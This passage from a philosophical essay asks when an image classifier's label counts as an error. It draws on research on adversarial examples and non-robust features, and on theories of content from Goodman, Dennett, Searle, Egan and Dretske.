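| Altered, with a new class set by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would get about 10 per cent right on CIFAR-10 and 11 per cent on the nine ImageNet groups.

The bottom row is the most impressive. A network that had learned from the visible shapes in those pictures would label ordinary dogs "cat" and do worse than guessing. These networks labelled many dogs "dog", although every dog in their training set had some other label. They must have learned to use some feature of the pictures labelled "dog" that also occurs in ordinary photographs of dogs.

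The bottom row also addresses an objection to the middle one. As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, a reply by Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations slightly shift robust features towards the new class too, and that a network can gain a little accuracy from this shift. In the bottom row, the old class determines the new one, so robust features are misleading overall and relying on them should lower accuracy.

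Another limitation is that the network used to make the alterations was trained on correct labels. The alterations carried some of the information it had learned, so the new networks did not learn the categories from scratch. But they could get that information only through patterns that people can't see, and it would have been useless if those patterns didn't also occur in ordinary photographs.

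The result helps explain why an alteration made for one network often works on others, even producing the same wrong label. Buckner reports that researchers found this after first expecting each alteration to work only on the network it was made for. The finding makes sense if different networks learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from them were also most often fooled by alterations made for the original network.

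This counts against Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that S matches its target only by coincidence in the training pictures, because at least some of what networks respond to also predicts categories in new photographs. But it also strengthens their doubt about "misclassification". If a network always relied partly on a faint pattern to recognise gibbons, the altered panda may get the label "gibbon" for much the same reason that many real gibbons do. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that we should see adversarial pictures as a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", since our surprise at them comes from our own idea of similarity.

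### Features of the animal or of the training

Later experiments complicate this account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They made some pictures that carried mainly robust features and others that carried mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each kind to predict labels, match different versions of the same picture, fill in missing patches or remove added noise.

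To compare the results, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's internal encoding and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with ordinary pictures under the same kind of training. A score of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Alterations transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

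Li and colleagues infer that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training, because they argue that a truly useful feature should help in every way of training. That requirement is debatable, since a bird's song can identify its species even if it doesn't help estimate the bird's weight. Their results do show that a network can learn a lot about pictures without the patterns that label-trained networks exploit, so not every successful vision system has to learn those patterns.

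Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had already offered an account that makes the same patterns seem less alien. They distinguish non-robust features that are accidents of a particular set of pictures from those that respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These pieces belong to the animal, even though they may look meaningless by themselves and be easy to alter.

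To look for such pieces, they trained networks on relabelled pictures of the kind that Ilyas and colleagues had made, in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on pictures in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On the nine ImageNet groups, networks trained with random new labels got between 24 and 31 per cent right, against 11 per cent for guessing. When the original class determined the new label, they still got between 22 and 24 per cent. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on this stricter version got only 11 to 14 per cent, against 10 for guessing.

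So there is some overlap, but little sign of it on CIFAR-10. The test also depends on being able to build a picture that carries only robust features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found that non-robust features re-emerge in networks trained on such pictures. Under a fairly strong alteration, a network trained on them in the ordinary way kept the right label for only 2 per cent of test pictures, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly to resist alterations. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones. That fits the idea of entanglement, but it also means that the pictures built to carry only robust features were less pure than the experiment needed.

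If Springer and colleagues are right about even some of these patterns, the contrast between a network that follows the animal and one that follows pixel statistics is too simple, because the statistics may be traces of part of the animal, such as its nose. Even so, a trace of a gibbon's fur in a photograph of a panda would not mean that the photograph shows a gibbon.

### Bugs in one network

Some alterations don't seem to use patterns from the data. In another reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran altered pictures in ways that changed one network's labels but not other networks', and found that a new network trained on these pictures did not learn the categories.

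Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs" and devised a way to measure how common they are. For each network they studied, they trained four more of the same design, each from a different random start. They measured how much altering a picture changed the average output of these four networks, then divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the average output hardly changed, so the alteration probably exploited a quirk of one set of weights. A score of 1 means that the output changed as much as it typically would between ordinary pictures of the two classes.

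On CIFAR-10, bugs were common among the smallest alterations. When the researchers let each colour value change by at most 1 step on a scale of 255, 64.3 per cent of successful alterations had scores below 0.1. At 3 steps the share was 39.6 per cent, and at 8 steps only 0.2 per cent. Larger alterations are apparently large enough to change the features that all the copies use.

The two kinds of picture also respond differently to flips, crops, slight rotations and colour shifts. After such changes, about 95 per cent of pictures with standard alterations kept the new label, while about 86 per cent of those altered to affect only one network went back to the original photograph's label. A training method that favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss also made bugs rarer, without making the network's features more robust. For the smallest alterations, it cut the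 share of low scores from 64.3 to 27.8 per cent.

This is good evidence that altered pictures have at least two causes, although Crawford and colleagues think the cases lie on a continuum. They also warn that their measure may fail where networks vary a lot between training runs.

The distinction between bugs and feature-based cases doesn't settle which labels are wrong. A bug departs from what networks of the same design usually do after the same training. By that standard, "gibbon" would count as correct for the altered panda if four retrained copies also gave that label, and "sheep" would count as correct for empty fields if all five networks had learned to print it. Agreement between copies can reveal where a label came from, but copies can share a fault. The pixel reading doesn't separate the two kinds of case either, because it makes a bug as correct as any other output.

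### Grue emeralds and lens flares

Buckner connects altered pictures to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two claims differ on what color emeralds will be after t. Goodman asked what justifies our expectation that they will be green.

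The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before t, green afterwards) could make the same objection to "green", which in their language means grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is entrenched in our habits of classifying, which might be a historical accident. Another philosopher, W. V. Quine, disagreed, arguing that people find green things similar because noticing that similarity helped their ancestors survive.

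StopSignDetector raises a version of the same problem. Being a photograph of a stop sign and having property S occur together in nearly all the training pictures, but someone can alter a picture so that it has only one of these properties. The training pictures don't determine which property the classifier should follow in new pictures. People find being a photograph of a stop sign the more natural property, and Quine's reply explains why. It doesn't show that only the properties people find natural are worth following, and Buckner suggests that networks may have found others. Similarly, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people can't, and a person would be wrong to dismiss those contrasts as noise.

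The comparison with "grue" understates how reliable non-robust features are. People who expected emeralds to be grue would be wrong after time t. Non-robust features still work on new photographs and mislead mainly when someone has tampered with the picture.

Even so, a pattern can reliably help predict something without being a property of it. Buckner mainly proposes that some non-robust features may be artefacts, regular patterns produced by the interaction between the world and the instrument used to observe it. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about the position and brightness of the lights, but its form depends partly on the lens. Another of his examples comes from his time in Germany, when sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route set off a visual migraine, with a jagged shape spreading across his field of view. It happened nowhere else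 while he lived there, so the shape was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

Buckner doesn't claim to know which non-robust features are artefacts. He recommends, among other methods, analysing the same data in many different ways, because a pattern that appears under all of them is less likely to come from any single method. Li and colleagues later ran a similar test, and the non-robust features did badly. This gives some support to the artefact explanation but isn't decisive, because a method can also miss a real pattern.

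He also warns that whether something is an artefact or a real feature depends partly on what people want to know. Lens flares are usually considered flaws, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put hundreds of them into a *Star Trek* film. If "artefact" just means an unwanted product of the method, calling the gibbon pattern an artefact assumes that someone wanted the network to do something else.

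### Predicting gibbons and being right about them

Suppose the faint pattern occurs in real photographs of gibbons and predicts them well, and the network used it for the panda exactly as it does for gibbons. Even on this account, the most favourable to the network, it doesn't follow that "gibbon" is the correct label for the altered panda.

Falling air pressure often comes before a storm, so a falling barometer needle is evidence of one. If someone seals the barometer in a box and pumps out some of the air, the needle falls and correctly shows the pressure in the box. Anyone who forecasts a storm from that reading is wrong, and the usual link between pressure and storms only explains why they made the forecast. In the same way, the altered picture of a panda may contain a pattern that usually goes with gibbons. The label would then be true if it meant "this pattern is present", but false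 if it meant "this is a gibbon".

The label might be right about what the picture looks like. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial pictures, many of them apparently meaningless, and asked which label a computer had probably given. People chose the computer's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks do capture what things look like, but cannot distinguish looking like something from being it. So for some of the meaningless pictures, the label may be less absurd than it first seems if it is taken as a description of appearance. But guessing a computer's answer from a list is different from saying that the picture looks like that thing, and the label given to the altered panda is wrong even about appearance, because the picture still looks like a panda.

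Buckner thinks there is usually no fact about what adversarial pictures "really" depict, since researchers usually make them artificially and only to get networks to label them differently from people. This is plausible for a picture generated from static, which no object helped to produce. It is much less plausible for the altered picture of a panda, because a panda sat in front of a camera and nearly everything in the picture still comes from that event. If a faint added pattern could stop it from being a picture of a panda, it is hard to see why dust on the lens or ordinary image compression would not do the same.

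The gibbon label can therefore be a mistake and also reveal what the network's category responds to.

The usefulness of a feature can't provide a separate standard either. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as useful if it agrees with y, the recorded label. Their accuracies, such as 63.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, measure how often a network's answer matched the recorded label on ordinary photographs. A researcher can say that a faint pattern predicts gibbons only after deciding which photographs show gibbons, and by that same decision the altered photograph shows a panda.

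## Human labels and purposes as the standard of correctness

When engineers calculate an error rate, they treat an output as wrong if it differs from the image's recorded label. This makes errors easy to count, but the recorded labels can themselves be wrong.

### Counting mismatches

Suppose a test set has n pictures, x₁ to xₙ, with recorded labels y₁ to yₙ, and a classifier f gives picture xᵢ the label f(xᵢ). Its error rate is

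error rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ],

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match, and Σ adds up the results for all n pictures.

Engineers can also choose how strictly to count errors. Campolo (2025), in *Loss*, a history of statistical ideas of error, quotes a well-known paper that reported two error rates for one network on ImageNet. The network's top label differed from the recorded one for 37.5 per cent of images, and the recorded label was missing from its top five for 17.0 per cent.

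Campolo contrasts this use of "error" with an older one. Astronomers who measured the same quantity several times got different results, and an error was the distance between a result and the true value, which nobody knew. In machine learning, an error is the difference between a model's response and the desired response, which is known because someone recorded it. A recorded label is therefore the output somebody wanted from the classifier. It is good evidence about the animal in the image only if that person looked carefully and knew what they were looking at.

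Suppose a test set has 100 animal pictures, and five of them show hamsters that someone recorded as "rabbit". Classifier A names the animal correctly in 96 pictures, including all five hamsters. Classifier B has learned the labellers' error and labels the five hamsters "rabbit", and it also mislabels three of the other animals.

| | Labels that differ from the recorded one | Labels that are false of the animal |
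|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 9 | 4 |
| Classifier B | 3 | 8 |

Five of the nine labels counted as errors for A correctly describe hamsters. The test ranks B well ahead of A, although B misidentifies twice as many animals.

The two counts can't differ by more than five here, because they agree on every picture whose recorded label is right. A few bad labels therefore matter little when a classifier gets a third of the pictures wrong, but they can decide which of two good classifiers ranks higher. A classifier that named all 100 animals correctly would have an error rate of 5 per cent against the recorded labels, which is worse than B's.

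Some recorded labels are true but incomplete. In *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, Turnbull and Čevora (2023) describe a photograph of a cat and a dog that one classifier labels "cat" and another labels "dog", and ask which classifier is correct. Both labels are true on the object reading, but if the collection allows only one label per picture, the test counts one of them as an error. They recommend recording every label that applies.

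Anyone who changes a test set's recorded label from "rabbit" to "hamster", or adds "cat" to "dog", is comparing the label with something else, so the recorded label can't itself be the standard of correctness. The standard depends on how people make the corrections. If they show each photograph to several people and take the most common answer, the new labels follow the appearance reading, and a convincing plush rabbit may keep the label "rabbit". If they instead ask whoever took the photograph what was in front of the camera, the new labels follow the object reading. The same formula can be used to calculate the error rate with either set of labels.

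Turnbull and Čevora suggest that people also apply a standard they seldom state, wanting classifiers to be unreliable in exactly the places where human vision is. People think it natural that they sometimes confuse photographs of dogs and muffins, but when faint noise makes a classifier label a pig "airliner", they take it as a sign that the machine sees badly. By this standard, "toy" is a forgivable label for a real rifle disguised as a toy, although on the object reading it is as false as "airliner" is for the pig.

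### Faults in the machine, the function and the specification

A classifier can output an unwanted label because its hardware is broken, because training gave it the wrong function, or because its makers asked for the wrong thing. Under the pixel reading, only broken hardware or an equivalent bug in the code can cause an error.

In the earlier example, a picture got scores of 3 for "rabbit", 2 for "squirrel" and 0 for "toaster". In binary, 3 is 11. If a damaged memory chip flips the left-hand digit, the rabbit score becomes 01, which is 1, and the machine prints "squirrel". This is a miscomputation, because the machine's output differs from that of the function its weights define. An engineer could discover it by running the same weights on a working machine and comparing the results.

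On the pixel reading, "squirrel" is wrong here because the trained function gives this array the label "rabbit". That remains so whatever the photograph shows. If it shows a squirrel that the network would normally have labelled "rabbit", the broken chip has produced a label that is true on the object reading and false on the pixel reading. (Even the claim that the chip is faulty assumes that the weights set the rule and not the damaged machine as it now behaves, and Saul Kripke argued that such claims depend on what a machine's designer intended.)

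When a classifier prints "rabbit" for a photograph of an empty meadow, the machine is usually running its trained function without a fault, but that function departs from the specification, the statement of what the program is supposed to do. If the specification is to print "rabbit" when, and only when, a photograph shows a live rabbit, the label is an error, though it is still correct on the pixel reading.

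A trained network's specification is harder to identify than an ordinary program's. Programmers usually write down what an ordinary program should do before they write the code, whereas a trained network's function comes from running a training program on examples. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, conclude that the trained model has no functional specification of its own. They propose to judge it as part of a system that also includes the training data and the training program. They count inconsistent data or a badly chosen setting as an error in the system's design, and a label that differs from the true one, such as "gibbon" for the panda, as an error of prediction.

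Buda and colleagues describe a face-recognition system trained on pictures of men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. If it is given a photograph of a man with feminine features, the output "female" would follow the pattern in its training pictures but be wrong about the man, while "male" would be right about him but depart from the pattern. Buda and colleagues allow either output to count as a miscomputation, depending on whether we compare it with the world or with the training sample, and nothing in the network determines which comparison matters.

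A function can also match its specification and still fail the people who rely on it. Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, describes traffic lights at a crossing of two roads, whose designer wants vehicles to cross as safely as possible. The specification is

□ (North = Red ∨ East = Red),

where □ means "always" and ∨ means "or", so at least one of the two lights must be red at every moment. Lights that stayed red on both roads for ever would satisfy this rule. So would lights that never gave pedestrians time to cross, because the specification does not mention them.

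Similarly, a farmer might ask for a program that sounds an alarm whenever a camera in the vegetable garden photographs a rabbit. A hare arrives, the classifier correctly labels it "hare", no alarm sounds, and the hare eats the lettuces. The farmer asked for the wrong thing, but no label was false on any of the three readings. This complaint is therefore of a different kind from the one about the meadow, though the farmer may say in both cases that the program got it wrong.

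### Letting users set the standard

Buda and colleagues start from an older theory in which a program's specification is the standard for judging its algorithm, its code and the machine that runs it. Some philosophers who accepted this theory concluded that a copy of a program can never malfunction, because every apparent malfunction is due to either faulty design or faulty hardware. The pixel reading implies much the same about a trained classifier.

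Buda and colleagues think that this theory gives designers too much authority. In 2000, Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retiree, began painting with the drawing tools in Excel, Microsoft's spreadsheet program. That same year Onel de Guzman, a student in Manila, wrote a virus that arrived as an email attachment, spread through people's address books and stole their passwords. The specifications of the software they used covered neither activity, so under this theory both are incorrect uses. But Excel's developers later promoted Horiuchi's technique and improved the drawing tools, whereas the response to the virus was to block downloaded macros, the small programs it relied on.

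On the alternative theory, software miscomputes, in this wider sense, only when it allows a use that its specification expressly forbids. An unforeseen use is not an error unless the specification comes to forbid it, and the specification changes as people find new uses and accept or reject them. A program is correct when the requirements of everyone involved, including its designers, owners, regulators and ordinary users, converge.

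Manganini's further reason for looking beyond the designer is that a specification consists of symbols, and the rule for the traffic lights is about red lights only because "Red" means red. Another specification can't explain why "Red" means red and not green, because its symbols would need the same explanation. She proposes that agreement in how people use a system takes the place of the designer's intention. Her argument applies equally to a file that says class 65 is "rabbit", because writing the word down does not explain what gives it its meaning.

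People who use the same classifier don't always agree on which labels are correct. A wildlife charity might object to the label "rabbit" for plush toys, while a toy shop might rely on it. "Correct" then has to mean correct for the charity or correct for the shop. Requirements can also conflict within a single use. Buda and colleagues mention a home insurance program that correctly recommends higher prices for people who live near a volcano, and so treats those people unfairly.

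Users may also care about how a classifier reaches its label. Buda and colleagues describe a classifier that had learned to tell wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. When it labels a wolf in snow "wolf", the label matches the record and is true of the animal. They still count this as an error of justification, because the label is right for the wrong reason. The concern is reasonable, since the classifier might label a dog in snow "wolf". But the fault is in the classifier's method, and the concern is about its future labels.

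### A coin machine in Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a vending machine to show how completely people's purposes can determine what counts as a mistake by a device. The machine sells soft drinks in the United States and contains a coin-checking mechanism that Dennett calls a two-bitser, after "two bits", slang for a quarter. A quarter puts the two-bitser into an internal state called Q, and it accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs, called slugs, also put it into state Q, and people say it has made a mistake.

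Anything with the right combination of features, such as weight and diameter, will trigger the mechanism, so it has its own equivalent of property S. Nothing inside it makes it a detector of quarters instead of a detector of quarters or slugs. Dennett says it is a quarter detector because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters. The owners could pay for a better sensor, but the expense isn't worthwhile if few customers carry slugs. Keeping the cheap sensor doesn't make the device a detector of quarters or slugs, because the owners still want it to detect quarters.

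Someone then ships the two-bitser to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is legal tender. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same metal stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the two coins apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa was an error in the United States but is correct in Panama, where accepting a US quarter is now the error. Only the machine's use has changed, since the coins still put it into exactly the same physical state as before.

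Dennett also considers when the change happens. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose this machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a success. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance there doesn't count as a success, but later ones do once people have put it to use. A counter inside the machine that still showed every coin accepted in the United States would make no difference.

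Likewise, if the wildlife charity sells its image classifier to the toy shop, labelling a plush rabbit "rabbit" changes from an error to a success, even though the weights stay the same. The standard therefore fails the test of independence.

Unlike state Q, the classifier's output has an English word attached, but that word comes only from the file that matches class numbers to names. If someone swapped two names in that file, the classifier would print "toaster" for rabbits, although its weights and scores would be unchanged. One could argue that a shopkeeper who finds it useful to have plush toys labelled "rabbit" is making good use of a false label, since a label's usefulness doesn't change what it means. But the shopkeeper could just as easily change the entry to "toy rabbit", which would be literally true of the toys.

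### Original and derived content

Many philosophers accept Dennett's account of the coin machine because they think the content of its states is derived, like the meaning of a road sign. A state has original content, by contrast, if it has that content without anyone assigning it. On this view, a person who takes a slug for a quarter has a false belief about quarters, no matter how anyone else interprets it.

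John Searle, the best-known defender of this contrast, argues in *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980) that intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about things, is a product of causal features of the brain. He argues that running a program is never enough for intentionality, because a human being could carry out the program and still lack it. For instance, a person could work through a classifier's multiplications with pencil and paper and write down "class 65" without knowing that the numbers came from a photograph, let alone one of a rabbit. If Searle is right, the calculation alone can't make the label about rabbits, and people have to give it that meaning.

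Dennett denies that people have anything that the coin machine lacks in principle. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates until 2401 in a capsule inside a robot built to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and sometimes form alliances with other robots, and it makes plans that its builder never foresaw. Anyone who thinks that artefacts have only derived content must say that this robot's content is derived too. But natural selection similarly produced human beings as machines that preserve their genes. If the robot's content derives from its builder's purposes, by the same reasoning ours derives from what evolution "designed" us to do.

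Evolution has no mind, and so no intentions to consult. Biologists can often work out what an organ or a brain state is for, but sometimes two accounts fit all the evidence equally well. Dennett thinks that in such cases there is no further fact to discover. He concludes that what people's thoughts mean is open to the same kind of interpretation as state Q, and that there is no deeper fact about content behind the interpretation in either case.

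The step from the robot to human beings is questionable. People can change what a road sign means by agreement, but not what human vision evolved to detect. Dennett says that natural selection represents nothing, so evolution has no content from which thoughts could derive theirs. If thoughts got their content from evolution, they would owe it to their history rather than to anybody's purposes, which is close to what defenders of original content wanted. His argument may still establish a different conclusion, that the content of a thought is sometimes indeterminate.

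*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), a reply to another paper by Dennett, separates four claims that he appears to make: that humans lack original content, that humans have only derived content, that there is no distinction between original and derived content, and that original content does not exist. It argues that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The second claim is also hard to combine with the third, because it presupposes the distinction that the third denies.

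Searle and Dennett both trace the standard for a simple classifier's labels to the people who use it, but they disagree about how far the classifier falls short of a person. Searle holds that a person's thought about a rabbit has a kind of content that no program could give a machine. Dennett holds that the classifier falls short only in complexity and in how it came about, and that neither its labels nor human thoughts have a "real" meaning independent of any interpretation.

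### Content as a gloss

A related view has become prominent in the philosophy of cognitive science. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises her 2025 book, which argues that scientists can explain what a brain mechanism does without assuming that its states are really about anything. They say which mathematical function the mechanism computes, how its physical parts compute it, and what in the normal environment makes this useful. For example, an early stage of vision computes how sharply light intensity changes across the image. This helps an animal find the edges of objects because light in its surroundings tends to change sharply at edges. If scientists add that the state represents an edge, they are giving what Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose.

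One purpose of a gloss is to distinguish accurate cases from mistakes. A frog's internal state when it snaps at something correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. According to Egan, a theorist may gloss the state as "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, "food" when explaining how it survives, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how the mechanism works. If someone tosses the frog a lead pellet, its state is mistaken under the first two glosses and accurate under the third.

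The three readings of "rabbit" fit this pattern closely. The charity counting wild rabbits has a reason to choose the object reading, a psychologist comparing the classifier with human vision has a reason to choose the appearance reading, and an engineer who wants to know what triggers the label has a reason to choose the pixel reading. If Egan's view extends to classifiers, the label has no real content for any of them to find or miss.

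Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's account as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, the view that talk of mental content is a useful fiction. Egan is a realist about the physical states to which scientists assign content, and a pragmatist about the content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the gloss as "a way of marketing one’s research" and argues that content plays a real role in explanation.

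A reader who commented on Egan's summary argued that scientists interpret a mechanism before they add any gloss. On this view, a scientist who describes a mechanism in a frog as catching prey has already decided what it is for, since a purely chemical description was also available. Egan replied that scientists do use content to describe the ability they want to explain, but need not use it in the explanation. If her example of edges is typical, this answers the objection for brains. But the question about a classifier was which of its labels are wrong, and on her account the explanation without content doesn't include that.

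In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin objects that even the mathematical description needs interpreting. He imagines a device that takes two symbols, each either @ or #, and outputs @ only when both are @. If @ means "true", the device computes "and", since its output is true only when both inputs are true. If @ means "false", the same device computes "or". Its physical behaviour fits both descriptions, and connecting it to more such devices doesn't settle which is right, because one can swap the two meanings throughout. So if the device should compute "and", somebody must have decided what @ stands for.

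Facchin also uses adversarial pictures against Egan. Researchers knew what kind of function image classifiers compute, yet these pictures surprised them. He argues that the mathematics therefore doesn't explain such errors, and that an explanation has to mention what the network represents in the world. The surprise is weaker evidence than he suggests, because researchers who had a network's weights had not worked out its label for every possible picture. A person who knows the rules of multiplication can likewise be surprised by a product.

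His example does show where the error lies. When a person reaches for a cup and overshoots, the brain may have miscalculated the distance, but a network that labels the altered panda "gibbon" calculates exactly what its weights determine. The mathematical description contains no mistake. The label counts as a mistake only when somebody says that it is supposed to be about the animal in the picture. Egan could accept this, since she thinks the purpose of a gloss is to sort outputs into accurate ones and mistakes. Facchin needs the stronger claim that the network itself represents pandas, and that doesn't follow from our needing a word like "panda" to describe the mistake.

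### One photograph and two verdicts

Once someone states what a classifier is for, it is clear whether a label is wrong. If the charity wants to find live rabbits, "rabbit" is the wrong label for the plush toy. Errors are no less serious when people set the standard. A program that misses a tumour has failed the patient, whether or not its output has any meaning of its own.

But suppose the charity had kept its classifier and given the toy shop a copy. Both classifiers receive the same photograph of a plush rabbit, perform the same arithmetic and print "rabbit", but only the charity's label is wrong. An engineer who compared every weight in the two classifiers would find no difference, and would have to ask the owners which one had made the mistake.

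## Whether correlation between label and picture can define error

The engineer with two identical classifiers had to ask their owners which one had made a mistake. On some theories of content, she could have found out by studying only a classifier and the pictures it receives. On the simplest of these theories, a state means whatever causes it or correlates with it. If that were true of the label "rabbit", the label's correlation with pictures would determine when it was wrong, regardless of what the owners wanted.

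### Horses and cows at night

Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* gives the formula from which such theories start: a state expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the state. Suppose horses regularly cause a certain state in a woman's brain, so that by the formula the state means "horse". One night she sees a cow in a dark field, takes it for a horse and goes into the same state. This looks like a mistake, but the formula does not count it as one. Cows at night also cause the state, and would do so again, so by the formula it means "horse, or cow at night", which is true of the animal in the field.

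The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or". The argument applies to every mistake, since whatever fooled the woman becomes part of what her state means. Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, writes that misrepresentation "is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content". He argues that this can count as a law even if cows rarely cause the state, because a cow will reliably cause it in some circumstances if they are described in enough detail, down to the light and the particular animal.

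For a classifier, the list of alternatives would begin "rabbit, or plush rabbit, or static of a certain kind" and go on until it covered every array that gets the label. Those are exactly the arrays with property S, so the simple causal theory leads to the pixel reading.

In people, the problem can also arise without a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* give the example of someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought, but the thought is not about the question. This version of the problem does not arise for an ordinary image classifier because it has no trains of thought.

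### How much a label tells us about rabbits and about pixels

Perhaps a label means whatever it correlates with best. To test this idea, suppose a collection has 10,000 pictures, of which 1,000 show rabbits. A classifier gives the label "rabbit" to 900 of the rabbit pictures and to 100 pictures without rabbits.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If something has probability p, our uncertainty about it in bits is

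H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Before we see a picture's label, the probability that the picture shows a rabbit is 0.1, so our uncertainty is 0.469 bits.

If the label is "rabbit", the probability rises to 0.9. The uncertainty is still 0.469 bits, because being 90 per cent sure that there is a rabbit leaves as much doubt as being 90 per cent sure that there isn't. If the picture gets any other label, the probability of a rabbit is 100 / 9,000, or about 0.011, and the uncertainty falls to 0.088 bits. The label is "rabbit" for a tenth of the pictures, so the average uncertainty that remains is

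0.1 × 0.469 + 0.9 × 0.088 ≈ 0.126 bits.

The label therefore carries 0.469 − 0.126, or about 0.34 bits of information about whether a picture shows a rabbit.

Property S also belongs to 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures, so before we see the label, our uncertainty about S is again 0.469 bits. A picture has S if and only if it gets the label, so the label removes all of this uncertainty and thus carries about 0.47 bits of information about S.

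Now suppose that the 100 other pictures all show hares in dim light, and that the collection has no more pictures of that kind. This gives us a third candidate, a disjunction, to compare with the other two.

| What the label might mean | Pictures that fit | How many of these get the label | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 1,000 | 900 | 0.34 |
| Rabbit, or hare in dim light | 1,100 | 1,000 | 0.42 |
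| Property S | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.47 |

The disjunction scores higher than "rabbit", and S scores higher than both. No candidate could score higher than S, because mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the label, which is also 0.469 bits. A candidate reaches that maximum only if knowing whether a picture fits it is enough to know whether the picture gets the label. (Lacking S scores the same, so the theory would also have to include the requirement that the label make its content more likely.) A theory that identifies a label's content with whatever correlates best with it therefore selects the reading on which the classifier makes no errors.

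The score for rabbits also depends on the mix of pictures. If a toy shop never photographs live animals, it is already certain that no picture shows a live rabbit, so the label carries no information about live rabbits. The label would still carry as much information as possible about S.

Some candidates for what a label means correlate with it equally well. In the comments on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about theories of this kind, Egan points out that a state that correlates with cows also correlates with undetached cow parts. Likewise, a picture that shows a rabbit also shows undetached rabbit parts, so the label carries 0.34 bits about each. Another commenter replies that causal explanations in terms of whole objects are more natural. That seems reasonable, but the correlation doesn't determine which explanations are more natural.

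### Perfect correlation

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske required a perfect correlation. As Buckner (2021) explains in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, a neural state N then indicates a state of affairs F only if

P(F | N) = 1,

which means that F is certain to be the case whenever N occurs. In the example, P(rabbit | label) is only 0.9, so the label does not indicate rabbits. It does indicate S, since P(S | label) is 1. It also indicates "rabbit, or hare in dim light" and "mammal". According to Cummins, Dretske identified a state's content with the most specific thing it indicates, which here is S.

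A state that occurs only when its content is true can never be false. Dretske therefore required perfect correlation only during a learning period. A teacher might show a child horses in good light until horses, and only horses, cause the right state. If a cow seen at night later causes that state, the state is false, because the learning period has already fixed its meaning.

Buckner objects that animals make mistakes while they learn, and that they settle for imperfect signals when better ones would be too hard to get. People can also keep improving a skill for decades, so learning may have no endpoint.

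These objections are weaker when the theory is applied to an image classifier. Its training ends at a definite moment, and an engineer may be able to train the network until it gives every training picture its recorded label. If those labels are all correct, "rabbit" will correlate perfectly with rabbits in the training pictures. The theory could then count it as an error when the trained network later labels static "rabbit".

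Fodor raised a different objection, which Cash illustrates in *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations* with a woman called Diedre. She learns to recognise kangaroos and later sees a wallaby, which triggers her kangaroo state. Causal laws cover what would happen as well as what does. If a wallaby triggers the state now, one would also have triggered it at the end of her training if she had seen one then. Her training therefore linked the state to kangaroos or wallabies, so her response to the wallaby counts as correct. Similarly, if the finished network labels some static "rabbit", it would have done the same if the engineer had shown it the static just after the last adjustment to its weights.

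Cash also reports Kim Sterelny's reply that a correlation can be reliable even though it could have failed, since otherwise no physical device would be reliable. Even if Sterelny is right and only the actual training pictures count, the ones labelled "rabbit" all showed rabbits, all looked like rabbits and, by the end of training, all had property S. The label therefore correlated perfectly with its content on all three readings of what it means.

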